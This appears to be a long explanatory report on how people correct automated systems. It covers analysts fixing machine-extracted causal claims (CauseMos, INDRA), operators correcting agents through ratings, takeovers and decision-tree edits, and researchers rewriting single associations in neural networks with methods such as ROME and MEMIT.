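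A model can produce a wrong forecast even when every statement in it is correct. In the South Sudan example, Delphi represented "human migration" by net migration, which is the number of people who enter a country minus the number who leave. This figure falls when families flee abroad and doesn't change when they flee to another part of the country. If the model treats more migration as higher net migration, its forecast will have the wrong sign, and correcting the original sentence won't help. Sharp and colleagues report that MITRE, the non-profit that evaluated the programme's technology, found the way Delphi set up its models somewhat opaque.

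### A trial with East African analysts

Husain and colleagues tested CauseMos with twenty technical analysts from East Africa who had 10 to 30 years of experience with food security. They ran the trial over video calls on five days. The analysts had three two-hour training sessions and used the system for about two to three hours a day. In fictional scenarios, they had to model and forecast food security from indicators such as crop production, household income and malnutrition, and recommend interventions. They answered questions at the end of each day, and the researchers grouped the answers by theme.

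The analysts could search material from 40,000 documents and build a causal model in 30 to 60 minutes, instead of spending weeks reading. They said they could consider connections that their usual six-week schedule left no time for, such as the links between fuel costs, foreign currency reserves and food. Five said that features such as visible evidence made them trust the system more. Four described obstacles to trust, including thin or missing evidence and uncertainty about how the software extracted its claims.

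Nine analysts reported difficulties or frustrations. Some concepts they expected were missing, some relationships were ambiguous or had no evidence, and checking and correcting the evidence took a lot of time. Eleven wanted more data or more information about the system, such as definitions and a user manual, and five wanted more training.

The trial supports the claim that CauseMos makes model-building faster, but it provides little evidence about whether the models were any good. Husain and colleagues do not report how many statements the analysts corrected, which kinds of error they found, or whether their corrections were right. The trial had no comparison group, and the researchers worked for Uncharted Software, which developed CauseMos. Uncharted Software (2020) also describes trials with users in Ethiopia as successful.

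### How often the readers were wrong

Sharp and colleagues give no accuracy figure for Eidos, although INDRA's belief scores depend on an accuracy figure for each rule. Better evidence comes from Big Mechanism, an earlier DARPA programme for which researchers developed INDRA. The programme's systems read papers on cancer biology and recorded each interaction between two molecules on an electronic "index card", with the supporting text.

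In the first evaluation, which MITRE (2018) describes in its final report on the programme, four teams' systems each processed 1,000 papers in a week. Scientists on the teams then filtered or edited the cards from 100 papers. Precision is the share of the scored cards that were right:

| Team | Precision, machine alone | Precision after human editing | Correct cards per day, machine alone | Correct cards per day after human editing |
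|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59% | 96% | 62 | 8 |
| 2 | 23% | 67% | 342 | 25 |
| 3 | 63% | 95% | 110 | 24 |
| 4 | 49% | 58% | 695 | 215 |

Human editing clearly improved precision. The fall in daily output overstates how many correct cards were lost, because the machines had seven days for 1,000 papers and the people had three days for 100. At that pace, a team that kept every correct card would still have produced about three-quarters fewer per day. Per paper, Team 3 lost almost no correct cards and Team 4 did better, but Team 1 lost roughly half and Team 2 roughly two-thirds. These are rough estimates, since MITRE scored cards from only 8 to 13 papers per submission.

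MITRE also asked eight scientists with little training in the task to write cards themselves. Their precision averaged 85%, well above the machines'. But when they had named both molecules correctly, they found the right database identifier for both only 31% of the time, compared with 70–81% for the machines. The labour supply error arises at the same step, matching a phrase to a standard concept, so an analyst who corrects it may well choose another wrong concept. The best results might come from having the person judge the sentence and the software look up the concept.

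By the end of Big Mechanism, the two best systems could plausibly explain 19 and 17 of 20 experimental results. They tolerated reading errors partly by giving more weight to claims that several sources supported. In the models that explained most of the results, more than half of the interactions came from human work, including existing databases.

In biology, claims could also be checked against experiments. *PLEIADES* (2019), a report from the research institute SRI International, describes software that looked for an experiment in the same paper to support each extracted claim. SRI had already recorded thousands of experiments in a form that software could use, and had about 70,000 by the end of the project. The team used these records to train software to recognise how papers describe experiments. Analysts who study famine or conflict have few experiments to consult, so a claim that many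 reports repeat is harder to test.

DARPA's Causal Exploration programme dealt with conflict and other complex military environments. In *Generating the CausX TA1 Assessment Data*, Kind, Numrich and Wartik (2020) describe choosing claims for people to assess from the output of four companies' reading software on 8,000 documents. They deliberately selected the best claims, so any accuracy measured on this sample would overstate the accuracy an analyst encounters. The databases they worked with kept the whole sentence behind each claim but had lost the exact words behind each person or place. One company's data had 1,267 sentences that mentioned Russia more than once, and nobody could tell which mention the software had used.

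### The cost of checking

The numbers in this example are invented, except for the document count. Suppose the software extracts five statements from each of the 40,000 documents, or 200,000 in all, and 40% are wrong, which is close to the lowest machine error rate in Big Mechanism's first evaluation. An analyst needs 20 seconds to read a sentence and decide whether the extracted statement matches it. A typical model has 40 edges, each based on 25 statements.

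| Task | Statements to check | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Check the whole collection | 200,000 | 1,111 hours, or 28 working weeks |
| Check everything behind one model | 1,000 | 5.6 hours |
| Check three statements for each edge | 120 | 40 minutes |
| Check a sample of statements that share one suspicious concept match | 50 | 17 minutes |

Checking the whole collection would take longer than the six weeks that analysts normally have for an entire study, and checking even one model would take several times as long as building it. Checking three statements per edge is feasible. If errors are independent, all three will be wrong for 6.4% of edges, which is two or three edges in the model. The analyst could look further into those edges or delete them. The other edges would have some support in the documents, but most of the wrong statements would stay in the database.

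Bulk correction removes far more errors per minute. Suppose 10,000 statements have been matched to food supply, and the sample suggests that 95% of them are really about labour supply. Moving them all in one action repairs 9,500 statements and breaks the 500 that were right. If nothing else is wrong with them, this cuts the number of wrong statements in the collection from 80,000 to 71,000. No one will notice the 500 new errors unless someone checks the statements again after the move.

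### Whether the corrections lasted

INDRA World, the version of INDRA for the World Modelers programme, combined the output of four programs that read documents. Its *Source code for indra_world.assembly.incremental_assembler* accepts five kinds of correction: discarding a statement, confirming it, changing its sign, reversing its direction or changing a concept. The server saves these corrections for each project.

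A correction applies to a merged statement and all the evidence behind it. If the software merged three sentences but read only two of them correctly, discarding the statement also removes the two it read correctly, and changing the sign moves all three to the opposite claim. An analyst therefore has to read all the evidence before correcting a merged statement, which slows checking further.

Corrections have little effect on the belief scores. A statement that an analyst confirms gets a score of 1, but one that an analyst repairs without separately confirming gets a score based on the reliability of the software that misread it. Discarding a statement doesn't lower the scores of other statements from the same faulty rule. The programmers evidently meant to address this, because they left the note "TODO: update belief model here" at the relevant points in the code.

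New documents can bring back an old error because the code that adds newly read statements to an existing collection does not check the list of corrections. If an analyst has discarded "rain reduces harvests" and the reading software extracts it again from next month's report, the statement returns unless another part of the system catches it. Rebuilding the collection from the beginning does apply the saved corrections. According to INDRA World's *REST API (indra_world.service.app)*, the server can also calculate how a set of corrections changes the rest of a project, but it skips this by default because the calculation can take a long time on large projects.

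Preventing the error from recurring would mean changing the reader. Eidos was well suited to this because its rules are readable, a web page shows which rule produced each statement, and a developer can edit a rule without retraining anything. INDRA World's *World Modelers INDRA service stack* describes a way to download corrections sorted by reader, so developers could have collected every error that analysts found in Eidos's output. Neither this documentation nor the CauseMos trial reports that anyone changed a reader in response to corrections, or that a reader stopped repeating a corrected error.

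Big Mechanism does provide an example of such a repair. The evaluations showed that systems often chose the wrong identifier for families of related proteins. One team compiled by hand a list of standard identifiers for these families, and its system's accuracy improved. The correction applied to every paper the system read afterwards. Developers made it after seeing a pattern across many errors, which one analyst working on a single model might never see.

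### Language models as readers

Neural networks had begun to outperform hand-written methods at parts of this task before language models took over the reading. One abstract on *John Bachman*, the ACL Anthology's page for a co-developer of INDRA, compares methods for detecting whether a text describes one thing as promoting or inhibiting another. The best network scored 0.968 and a method based on linguistic rules scored 0.862 on F1, a measure that accounts for both missed cases and false positives and has a maximum of 1.

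*PROMETHEUS* (2026) uses large language models to extract causal claims from papers, company filings, reviews and other material. It keeps the claims in many small local models, each with its sources and a measure of support, instead of merging everything into one graph. It then compares overlapping models to show where they agree or contradict each other. *Odyssey* (2026) explains that the system treats an extracted claim that "X causes Y" as evidence for a local model, and no longer as the final product. An analyst could then see that two groups of reports disagree about the effect of food aid on prices, where a merged graph might show only a grey edge.

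This helps people notice errors, but the reading software becomes harder to correct. A developer could find the Eidos rule that misread a sentence and rewrite it. A language model has no such rule to edit, because what it has learned is in its weights. It may also add a claim from its training that the document doesn't contain, so checking the source sentence matters even more. *PROMETHEUS* proposes to measure provenance, the time experts need to find their way around, and whether a second run gives consistent results, but its abstract reports none of these measurements.

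Consistency between runs also affects whether corrections keep applying. INDRA World matches a correction to a statement using a code it calculates from the statement's content, including its concepts and location. If a language model rereads the same report and matches a phrase to a slightly different concept, the code changes and the saved correction no longer applies.

Language models can also help check the extracted claims. The software project *indra belief model* uses one to score INDRA's extractions. According to the project, tests on 200 records overstate performance by 4 to 5 percentage points compared with tests on 3,000 or more. Automatic scoring could direct analysts to the statements most likely to be wrong, but if the same model both reads the documents and scores the extractions, it may score its own misreadings as correct.

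A more cautious approach lets software find the relevant sentences and leaves the modelling to people. Veldhuis, Blok and colleagues (2024) tested language-processing models on identifying causal sentences in three cases in *From text to model*, a study from the Dutch research organisation TNO. Analysts who work this way read each sentence before adding it to the causal model, so they have fewer of the software's mistakes to correct, but they cannot cover 40,000 documents in an hour.

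## Correcting an agent by taking over or by editing its decision tree

An analyst who doubts a causal claim can read the sentence it came from, but the operator of a drone that lands itself usually has nothing comparable to read, because the drone's policy is a neural network and a bad habit can't be traced to a single weight. Researchers have tried two solutions. In one, the operator signals disapproval or takes the controls, and the agent learns from that. In the other, developers train the policy as a decision tree, a chart of questions that leads to actions, so that a user can find the wrong branch and change it.

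### Learning from disapproval

*Deep TAMER* (Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, 2017) describes a method from the US Army Research Laboratory and two universities. A trainer watches an agent play the Atari game Bowling and sends a signal h, which is higher for better behaviour. The agent learns a function Ĥ(s, a) that predicts how the trainer would rate action a in situation s, and always takes the action with the highest predicted rating.

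The signal therefore stands for the trainer's opinion of what the agent has just done. It is not the score of the game, and it does not tell the agent what to do instead. The learning rule is the usual one of moving a network's weights in small steps that reduce an error, which here is

L = w × (Ĥ(s, a) − h)²

where w is the probability that the trainer meant this particular action. If the network predicts 0.5 for a throw and the trainer signals −1, the rule lowers the prediction. Once it falls below the prediction for another action, the agent changes its play.

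The factor w is necessary because people react late. The researchers assumed that a signal refers to something that happened between 0.2 and 4 seconds earlier, with every moment in that window equally likely. The game runs at about 20 steps a second, so each signal applies to about 76 steps, and the agent needs many signals to separate the steps that mattered from the rest. When the researchers tried a formula that favoured more recent steps, the agents did worse, probably because trainers waited to see how many pins fell.

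Nine people each played two games, practised giving feedback for 10 minutes and then trained an agent for 15 minutes. On average, the agents overtook their trainers' scores after 7 minutes and a professional game tester's after 15. Six of the nine trainers produced an agent that played better than they did. Two standard reinforcement-learning methods, which learn from the game's score alone, learned nothing useful in 15 minutes. After days of training, earlier systems of this kind had scored only 35 to 70 points out of a possible 270.

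This suggests that an operator could improve an agent's performance on a task they can judge but not perform themselves, such as a difficult landing. Bowling suits the method, though, because every throw has a visible result within seconds. An operator may not learn for hours whether a patrol route was a good choice, and a signal sent then would apply to the agent's last four seconds of actions.

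### Feedback after the trainer has left

*GUIDE* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2024) tested a successor to Deep TAMER with 50 adult trainers who had no prior knowledge of the tasks. The tasks were three simulated games: bowling, finding treasure in a maze, and hide-and-seek. The trainer rates the agent continuously by moving a mouse over a scale. The software adds each rating to the game's own reward, and the agent learns to maximise the total over time, whereas a Deep TAMER agent maximises only immediate approval. A second network learns to imitate the trainer's ratings so that training can continue after the trainer leaves. With ten minutes of feedback, the agents' success rate was up to 30% higher than that of agents trained without a person.

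The imitation also copies the trainer's inconsistencies. Ji and Chen (2025), in *Pref-GUIDE*, went back to the ratings from these 50 people and found that the same person often rated similar behaviour very differently. They think trainers change their standards, rewarding an agent for exploring early on and later expecting it to head for the goal. Suppose a trainer gives aimless wandering +0.6 in the first minute and −0.4 in the ninth. A network that predicts ratings will settle near +0.1, which matches neither rating.

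Ji and Chen's method compares only pairs of moments within the same five seconds, when the trainer's standard has probably not changed, and records which one the trainer rated higher. Ten ratings within five seconds give 45 comparisons. A second version trains a separate model of each person's preferences and combines their predictions by vote. The first version beat direct imitation of the ratings when the feedback was good. The voting version did well with a wide range of trainers, and in the more complex games it beat a detailed reward that experts had designed.

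Voting removes the effect of one person's tiredness or inattention but leaves errors that most trainers share, and it could override the one operator who has noticed a real danger.

### Taking the controls

A takeover shows the agent a better action, whereas a bad rating leaves the agent to find one by trial and error. In *Efficiently Combining Human Demonstrations and Interventions for Safe Training of Autonomous Systems*, Goecks, Gremillion and colleagues (2018) used takeovers to teach a simulated drone to land on a small platform on top of a ground vehicle. A person first demonstrates some landings with a joystick, and the agent learns to imitate them. The agent then flies while the person watches. If the drone drifts off course, the person holds down a trigger, flies it back and lets go of the trigger.

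The takeover corrects the flight in progress and supplies new training data. At each moment of human control, the software records the drone's instrument readings and the person's joystick inputs. While the drone is still flying, the software adjusts the policy to reduce the squared difference between the agent's action and the person's.

Four people trained agents with demonstrations alone, takeovers alone, or demonstrations followed by an equal number of flights with takeovers. The researchers then had each agent attempt 100 landings and counted an attempt as a success if the agent landed within half a metre of the platform's centre.

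| Training flights | Successful landings, demonstrations alone | Successful landings, demonstrations then takeovers |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 54% | 75% |
| 20 | 76% | 90% |

Takeovers alone gave the worst results, since an untrained agent flies more or less at random and has no basic skill to refine. A standard reinforcement-learning method with the same four controls could not land the drone even after 1,000 attempts. The exact size of the advantage over demonstrations is uncertain because there were only four participants. There is good reason to expect some advantage, though, because takeovers begin in the positions that the agent's mistakes lead to, while people who demonstrate a landing fly it well and so record few examples of recovering from a bad approach.

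The combined method also required less human flying. Over 20 flights, it used about 1,575 stored moments of human control, 38% fewer than demonstrations alone. At 10.5 moments a second, this comes to two and a half minutes at the controls instead of four. However, the person also had to watch the rest of every flight and be ready to step in.

### Tuning a robot's planner with four takeovers

Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *APPLI*, applied takeovers to a wheeled robot whose route planner is conventional software and not a neural network. The planner has settings such as its maximum speed and the margin it keeps around obstacles. An engineer normally adjusts these by hand, at the risk of making the robot worse in places where it already drives well. With APPLI, the robot learns separate settings for different kinds of place:

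1. The robot gets stuck or drives badly, and a person stops it.
2. The person drives it back to where the trouble began, then drives that stretch properly.
3. The software searches for the settings that would make the planner drive as much like the person as possible.
4. A classifier learns to recognise this kind of place. If its confidence is high enough, the robot uses the new settings. Otherwise it uses the default ones.

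One of the researchers made four takeovers. In two, the robot had failed to find a way through a tight space, and in the other two it was driving too slowly or jerkily. The team compared the results with the default settings and with a full demonstration, in which the person also drove the stretches that had caused no trouble. These are average times to finish a course over five runs, with 200 seconds as the penalty for getting stuck:

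| Course | Default settings | Two takeovers, when stuck | All four takeovers | Full demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Course used for training | 134 s | 77 s | 71 s | 78 s |
| New course | 109 s | 71 s | 59 s | 62 s |

The robot took longer after learning from the full demonstration than after learning from the four takeovers, although the demonstration contained more human driving. The researchers suggest that the person drove too cautiously in places where the planner had been doing well, and the robot learned this caution. An operator should therefore take over only when something is wrong.

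The settings learned from four takeovers also worked in places the robot had never been. Across 300 simulated courses, the robot was significantly faster than with its default settings in 44% and significantly slower in 3%.

### What a takeover leaves out

The team also tested the robot without the classifier's confidence check, so that it always had to use one of the settings learned from takeovers. With only the two takeovers from tight spaces, the robot was significantly slower than the default planner in 50% of the simulated courses and faster in 10%, because it drove everywhere at the slow speed it had learned for narrow gaps. Restoring the check cut the share of significantly slower courses to 4%. With all four takeovers, the check made little difference, probably because one of the extra takeovers had taught the robot to drive fast in open spaces.

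A confidence check helps the agent decide where a lesson applies, but not work out what the lesson was. The operator knows why they took over, but the recording contains only sensor readings and joystick movements, so it doesn't show which feature of the scene the agent had misjudged.

An invented vehicle shows how this can go wrong. The vehicle chooses its speed, from 0 (stopped) to 1 (full speed), with the formula

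speed = 1 − 1 × (obstacle ahead) + 0 × (green)

where each feature is 1 if present and 0 if absent. It stops in front of tall grass, because its laser scanner registers the grass as an obstacle. The operator takes over and drives through at full speed. The software then adjusts the two weights to reduce the squared difference between the vehicle's speed and the operator's. Both features were present, so both weights move by the same amount until the vehicle would also drive through the grass at full speed:

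speed = 1 − 0.5 × (obstacle ahead) + 0.5 × (green)

The vehicle now comes to a grey stone wall. The obstacle feature is 1 and the green feature is 0, so it drives into the wall at half speed. Before the correction, it would have stopped. The operator wanted to teach it that grass is harmless, but the correction also reduced the weight it gives to obstacles.

One recording of the operator stopping at a wall would prevent this. With both examples, the weights settle at −1 for an obstacle and +1 for green, and the vehicle handles grass and walls correctly. But nobody takes over when a vehicle is already stopping at walls, and Goecks and colleagues' method stores only the moments when a person is in control, so the vehicle's correct stops would not enter the training data. Unless the original demonstrations included a wall, the operator would have to think to demonstrate stopping at one. The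 operator could mention the grass directly if the system accepted advice in words, as Berkeley's driving model does.

Takeovers can also correct the wrong part of a system. The landing drone in Goecks and colleagues' experiment received the platform's position from a separate, hand-written vision program. If that program mistook a pale roof for the platform, the operator's takeovers would leave the program unchanged and teach the policy to steer away from the position it received, which would do harm whenever that position was right.

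### Editing the policy directly

If the vehicle's policy were a decision tree, the operator could correct the same fault by adding one question:

```
Obstacle ahead?
    no  -> drive at full speed
    yes -> Is it grass?
               yes -> drive at full speed
               no  -> stop
```

With the edit, the user specifies which feature matters, and the vehicle still stops at walls. The edit works only if the vehicle can recognise grass, and operator-written rules had the same limit. The user also has to understand the tree well enough to put the question in the right place. Two US defence-funded studies from Georgia Tech and MIT Lincoln Laboratory tested how people work with such trees.

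### Reading a tree during the task

In *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming*, Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues (2022) paired people with an agent in the building game Minecraft. The agent gathered materials and made parts, while the person built a house from 89 pieces. Depending on the condition, an on-screen panel showed nothing about the agent's policy, a short phrase describing what it was doing, or its full decision tree with the active branch highlighted. Participants could not edit the tree.

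In the first experiment, 48 people watched recorded games and answered questions at intervals. Both kinds of explanation helped them understand the agent's decisions, but only the tree helped them predict what the agent would do next.

In the second experiment, 30 people with at least 20 hours' Minecraft experience built the house themselves. The researchers sorted them into 17 experts and 13 novices by how fast they had built it alone. Novices finished significantly faster with the short phrase than with no explanation or with the tree. Experts were significantly slower with explanations. They were also slower when the panel showed how the agent interpreted their actions as well as how it chose its own. Paleja and colleagues suggest that the experts already had a good idea of what the agent would do, so the panel only distracted them.

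Nevertheless, both experts and novices rated the agent as more intelligent and a better teammate when they could see its tree. A military force that chose its display by asking users would probably choose the tree, even though it made nobody faster. The tree's advantage was in prediction, among people who were watching a game without having to play. This is a reason to show the tree between missions, when the operator has time to study and change it.

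### Editing a tree between rounds

Paleja, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Designs for Enabling Collaboration in Human-Machine Teaming via Interactive and Explainable Systems*, gave users that opportunity in Overcooked, a game in which two players cook and serve soup together. In one kitchen, a barrier separated the players, so they had to pass each other ingredients. In the other, they could work alone or together, but soups that mixed ingredients earned more. The 50 participants were 18 to 32 years old, and most were engineering students. Each played four rounds in each kitchen and belonged to one of five groups of ten:

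| Group | Agent's policy | Between rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Editing | Decision tree | The user edits the tree |
| Automatic | Decision tree | Software retrains the tree for five minutes on the user's play and shows the result |
| Viewing | Decision tree | The user sees the tree, which never changes |
| Hidden | Decision tree | The user sees nothing, and the tree never changes |
| Network | Neural network | The user sees nothing, and the network never changes |

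The trees used 13 yes-or-no facts, such as what each player was holding. Each end point of a tree gave probabilities for whole tasks, such as fetching an onion. Users could add or remove questions, change the tasks and alter the probabilities, with no time limit. A finished tree could have up to 16 end points.

The trees began at a disadvantage. These are the average scores with the simulated partners used in training:

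| Kitchen | Decision tree | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| With a barrier | 315 | 403 |
| Without a barrier | 171 | 295 |

When the agents worked with people, the researchers compared each person's best score from four rounds. In the kitchen with a barrier, the network group did significantly better than all four tree groups. In the open kitchen, it did significantly better than every tree group except the editing group, which did significantly better than the group that could only view the tree. Viewing the tree brought no measurable benefit over not seeing it.

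The editing group improved significantly over the four rounds in the open kitchen. Practice alone probably doesn't explain this, because the groups whose agent never changed did not improve significantly. The automatic group also improved, so an agent can adapt to its partner without the person having to find the fault.

The readable policy therefore performed worse in most of the comparisons, but readability may not be the cause. The network already played better before participants worked with it, and no group worked with a tree that played equally well. Good trees are hard to train. The researchers started with trees of 256 end points, but after they removed the branches that could never be used, only two end points remained for one kitchen and three for the other. A policy that small contains few learned behaviors. Editing may have helped more in the open kitchen because the tree there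 had more room to improve.

The result for the editing group also doesn't prove that an edited tree is as good as a network. With ten people in each group, the study could easily have missed a real difference. In the open kitchen, no group came close to 408, the score of two simple hand-written agents that shared ingredients. The network had learned to work mostly on its own, and its users had no way to tell it to cooperate.

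Some people were much better at editing than others. In the barrier kitchen, several members of the editing group beat the network group's best score in the third and fourth rounds, even though the editing group as a whole did worse. In the open kitchen, people who already knew about decision trees improved more. Participants rated the system's ease of use at 58 on average, but some gave it more than 75 and others less than 35. Scores in the barrier kitchen fell after the first round of editing and recovered only by the last, so some early edits probably did harm. Paleja and colleagues suggest letting users try out an edited tree in simulation before they rely on it. Military vehicles should require this step, because otherwise a bad edit would first be tested on a mission.

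### Who made the corrections

None of these studies reports using trained military operators, and only one tested a physical machine:

| Study | People | Setting | Human input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warnell and colleagues | 9 trainers, background not stated | Atari game | 15 minutes of ratings |
| Goecks and colleagues | 4 participants, background not stated | Drone simulator | Up to 20 flights per method |
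| Wang and colleagues | 1 of the researchers | Real robot, then simulation | 4 takeovers |
| Zhang and colleagues | 50 adults without prior training | Simulated games | 10 minutes of ratings |
| Paleja and colleagues, Minecraft | 48 viewers and 30 players | Video game | None, as users could not change the agent |
| Paleja and colleagues, Overcooked | 50 people, mostly engineering students | Video game | Edits after each round, without a time limit |

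The Minecraft study used expert players, so its results may not carry over to soldiers who know their equipment well. A trained drone pilot would probably make better takeovers than a student, and might more easily explain what the agent had misjudged, but a pilot on operations has other things to watch. Goecks and colleagues acknowledge that their method requires constant supervision, and propose that the agent should stop and ask for help when it has little confidence in its next action. This would let one operator look after several drones, as long as the agents had low confidence whenever they were wrong, because an agent that is confident in a learned error would not ask for help.

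## Changing one learned fact or rule inside a neural network

Users could edit the Overcooked agent's decision tree because it consisted of questions they could read. A neural network contains no such questions, but researchers can change a single association in its weights with a short calculation and no retraining. This is the most direct repair for a learned error because it replaces the false association itself. For several years its reported success rates were close to 100%, but a stricter test in 2025 found an average below 40%.

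### From switching off units to rewriting a rule

Direct editing started with networks that generate pictures. In *Rewriting a Deep Generative Model*, Bau, Liu and colleagues (2020) worked with a network trained on photographs of churches, some of which had stock-photo watermarks. The network sometimes put similar text across the churches it generated.

An older technique looks for the units responsible. A unit is one of the many channels through which a layer of the network passes numbers to the next. The researchers marked the unwanted text in ten pictures, found the 60 units whose activity matched it best, and set them to zero. They compared this with their own method, which rewrites one association in one layer, and counted the visible watermarks in 1,000 pictures:

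| | Text in the middle | Text at the bottom |
|---|---|---|
| Original network | 64 | 26 |
| 30 units switched off | 0 | 6 |
| 60 units switched off | 0 | 4 |
| One association rewritten | 0 | 0 |

Switching off all 60 units also began to distort the churches, so some of those units must have helped draw other things. Rewriting the network changed little except the text.

The method can also change what the network draws. When the researchers replaced domes with spires, 92% of the dome area changed as intended, compared with 41% when they retrained all the weights on the same request. Retraining also altered the rest of the picture far more than the edit did. In another test, they reversed a rule about light in a network that generated kitchens. The network had learned to add reflections to tables when it added windows to walls. After the edit, it reduced the reflections instead.

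A user makes such a change by copying an object from one picture, pasting it into another and marking a few similar places where the change should apply. For example, a user can copy a rider's helmet, paste it onto a horse's head and mark the heads of several other horses. About eight seconds later, the network puts hats on horses in every new picture. Bau and colleagues designed this interface for novices, but the people in their evaluation judged only how realistic the pictures looked.

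Their acknowledgements list two DARPA programmes, XAI and SAIL-ON. XAI helped pay for one of the most direct methods of correction, even though it treated correction as optional.

### A layer as a memory

Bau and colleagues treat a layer as a memory. It receives a list of numbers k, which they call a key, and multiplies it by its weights W to produce another list v, the value:

Wk = v

In the church network, a key might represent the top of a tower, and its value the shapes to draw there. To rewrite the rule, someone chooses a key k* and a new value v*. The new weights must turn k* into v* and change the values of all other keys as little as possible. The calculation has three steps:

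1. Find the gap between the value the layer should give and the value it gives now, which is v* − Wk*.
2. Build a detector, a list of numbers that gives exactly 1 when multiplied by k* and stays close to 0 for the keys the layer meets most often.
3. Multiply the gap by the detector and add the result to the weights.

The value for k* then changes by the whole gap, and the value for any other key changes by a fraction of it that depends on how strongly the detector responds to that key.

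To build the detector, the software needs a record of which keys are common. This is the table C, the sum of kkᵀ over a large sample of keys, where ᵀ means writing a column of numbers as a row. Multiplying k* by the inverse of C reduces the parts of k* that common keys share. Dividing by (C⁻¹k*)ᵀk* then makes the response to k* exactly 1. The complete formula is

W' = W + (v* − Wk*)(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*)

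Of all the changes that give k* its new value, this one has the smallest total effect on the sampled keys, measured in squared differences.

An example with two numbers per key shows where side effects come from. Suppose the original layer returns every key unchanged, so W has the rows (1, 0) and (0, 1). C has the same rows, which treats both parts of a key as equally common. The edit should make the key (1, 1) return (1, 3). The gap is (0, 2) and the detector is (0.5, 0.5), so the new weights have the rows (1, 0) and (1, 2). The last column of the table repeats the calculation for a sample in which the key (1, 0) appears nine times and (0, 1) once.

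| Key | Value before the edit | After, both parts equally common | After, first part more common |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1), the target | (1, 1) | (1, 3) | (1, 3) |
| (1, −1) | (1, −1) | (1, −1) | (1, −2.6) |
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | (1, 0.2) |
| (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 2) | (0, 2.8) |

In the third column, the key (1, −1) keeps its value because the detector's two halves cancel out. The key (1, 0) overlaps with the target, so the edit unintentionally changes its value. In the last column, the common key (1, 0) changes much less, but the other two change more. The formula reduces changes to common cases by allowing larger changes to rare ones, so an evaluator who tests only common cases will underestimate the damage.

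Real layers have more room. One with 512 numbers per key can hold 512 keys that don't overlap at all. With more keys than that, some must overlap, and editing one of those will affect others.

### Vehicles on snow

*Editing a classifier by rewriting its prediction rules* (Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues, 2021) applied the method to networks that recognise objects. One of its tests closely resembles the invented truck detector. In that test, a classifier trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, made errors on vehicles in heavy snow.

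The researchers took one photograph of a police van, marked the road and covered it with a snow texture. They used the edited layer's input for the snow as the key and its output for the original road as the new value. After the edit, the network processed snow much as it processes road. It made fewer errors on real photographs of several kinds of vehicle on snow, although the example showed only a police van. Retraining on the same picture brought no improvement.

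Side effects were small. Of ImageNet's 50,000 test pictures, 246 contain snow, and the classifier's accuracy on these fell from 92.27% to 91.05%, a net loss of three correct classifications.

A second test used a classifier that labelled household objects as iPods if someone stuck a piece of paper reading "iPod" on them. A single edit that made the network treat the word as blank paper removed all of these errors. Retraining on a single picture also removed many of them, but some retrained versions began to associate the word with the object in that picture, or became worse at recognising real iPods.

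In a larger set of artificial tests, the researchers changed one element of many pictures, such as turning ordinary wheels into wooden ones. They edited each network with a few examples from one class of object, such as cars. With three examples, the edit often cut errors in other classes by more than 20 percentage points. Retraining helped with the class used in the examples but usually caused more errors than it fixed in other classes.

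This is good evidence that an edit generalises better than retraining on the same few pictures, but not that it beats retraining on several hundred labelled photographs of trucks on snow, which a developer would normally try. The edit also needed more than the single picture, because the researchers used other test cases to choose which layer to edit and how strongly.

The edit also did not remove the network's reliance on the ground. In the toy truck detector, the equivalent repair is to count snow as dark ground. A truck on snow then scores 2 + 1.5 − 2.5 = 1, so the detector finds it, but a truck on pale gravel still scores −0.5, so the detector misses it. Setting the weight for dark ground to zero and adjusting the constant would have fixed both cases. Counting snow as dark ground only extends the false association to one more surface, so the developer would need another edit for gravel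 and another for grass.

Someone also has to know that snow is the problem. Santurkar and colleagues test for this kind of problem by altering one element across many pictures and measuring how far accuracy falls. When they altered grass, a classifier's accuracy on croquet balls fell by 25%, while its accuracy on collies did not change. This test can reveal a shortcut before it causes a failure in the field, provided the developer thinks to test the right element. Developers must still judge whether to make the edit, because treating snow as road could do harm if the system needs snow to recognise other things.

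DARPA's SAIL-ON programme, the US Air Force Research Laboratory and the Air Force's Artificial Intelligence Accelerator helped fund this work. *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors* (2026) builds on the same kind of edit to image classifiers, and uses cars with wooden wheels as an example.

### Editing facts in a language model

A language model writes by repeatedly predicting the next word or part of a word. If it completes "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle", its weights must hold that fact in some form. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, looked for the place with a method they call causal tracing:

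1. Give the model the sentence and save all the numbers it computes at every layer.
2. Run it again with random noise added to the words "Space Needle", so that it will probably no longer answer "Seattle".
3. Repeat the noisy run, but restore the saved numbers at one layer and one word. If "Seattle" becomes likely again, those numbers carried the fact.

Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the numbers at one middle layer for the last part of the subject's name recovered 8.7 of those points. The researchers concluded that middle layers retrieve facts about a subject when the model reaches the end of the subject's name.

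Their editing method, ROME, applies the formula at one of these layers. The key is the average of the numbers that the edited weights receive for "Space Needle" in various contexts. The software finds the new value by searching for numbers that make the model answer "Paris", with a penalty for changing how the model categorizes the Space Needle. The researchers estimated C from Wikipedia text, so subjects that Wikipedia seldom mentions may get less protection. These could include many of the units and equipment in a military archive.

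In a test on 10,000 facts, the model gave the new answer after 99.8% of ROME's edits and 99.6% of edits made by ordinary retraining, so the test showed little difference between the two methods.

*Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) introduced MEMIT, which can insert thousands of facts at once and spreads the change over several layers. These are the results after 10,000 edits to GPT-J, a model with six billion weights:

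| | New answer to the original question | New answer to a reworded question | Unrelated question answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 26.4% | 25.8% | 27.0% |
| Retraining | 69.6% | 64.8% | 24.1% |
| ROME, one edit after another | 21.0% | 19.6% | 0.9% |
| MEMIT | 96.7% | 89.7% | 26.6% |

ROME left the model almost useless, while MEMIT did little harm by this measure. A second test involved inserting 10,000 false statements and checking facts about similar subjects, which should have stayed the same. MEMIT's success rate was 98.9%, but the score for similar subjects fell from 83.5% to 73.7%. Here an edit counted as a success if the model gave the new answer a higher probability than the true one, even if it would have written neither.

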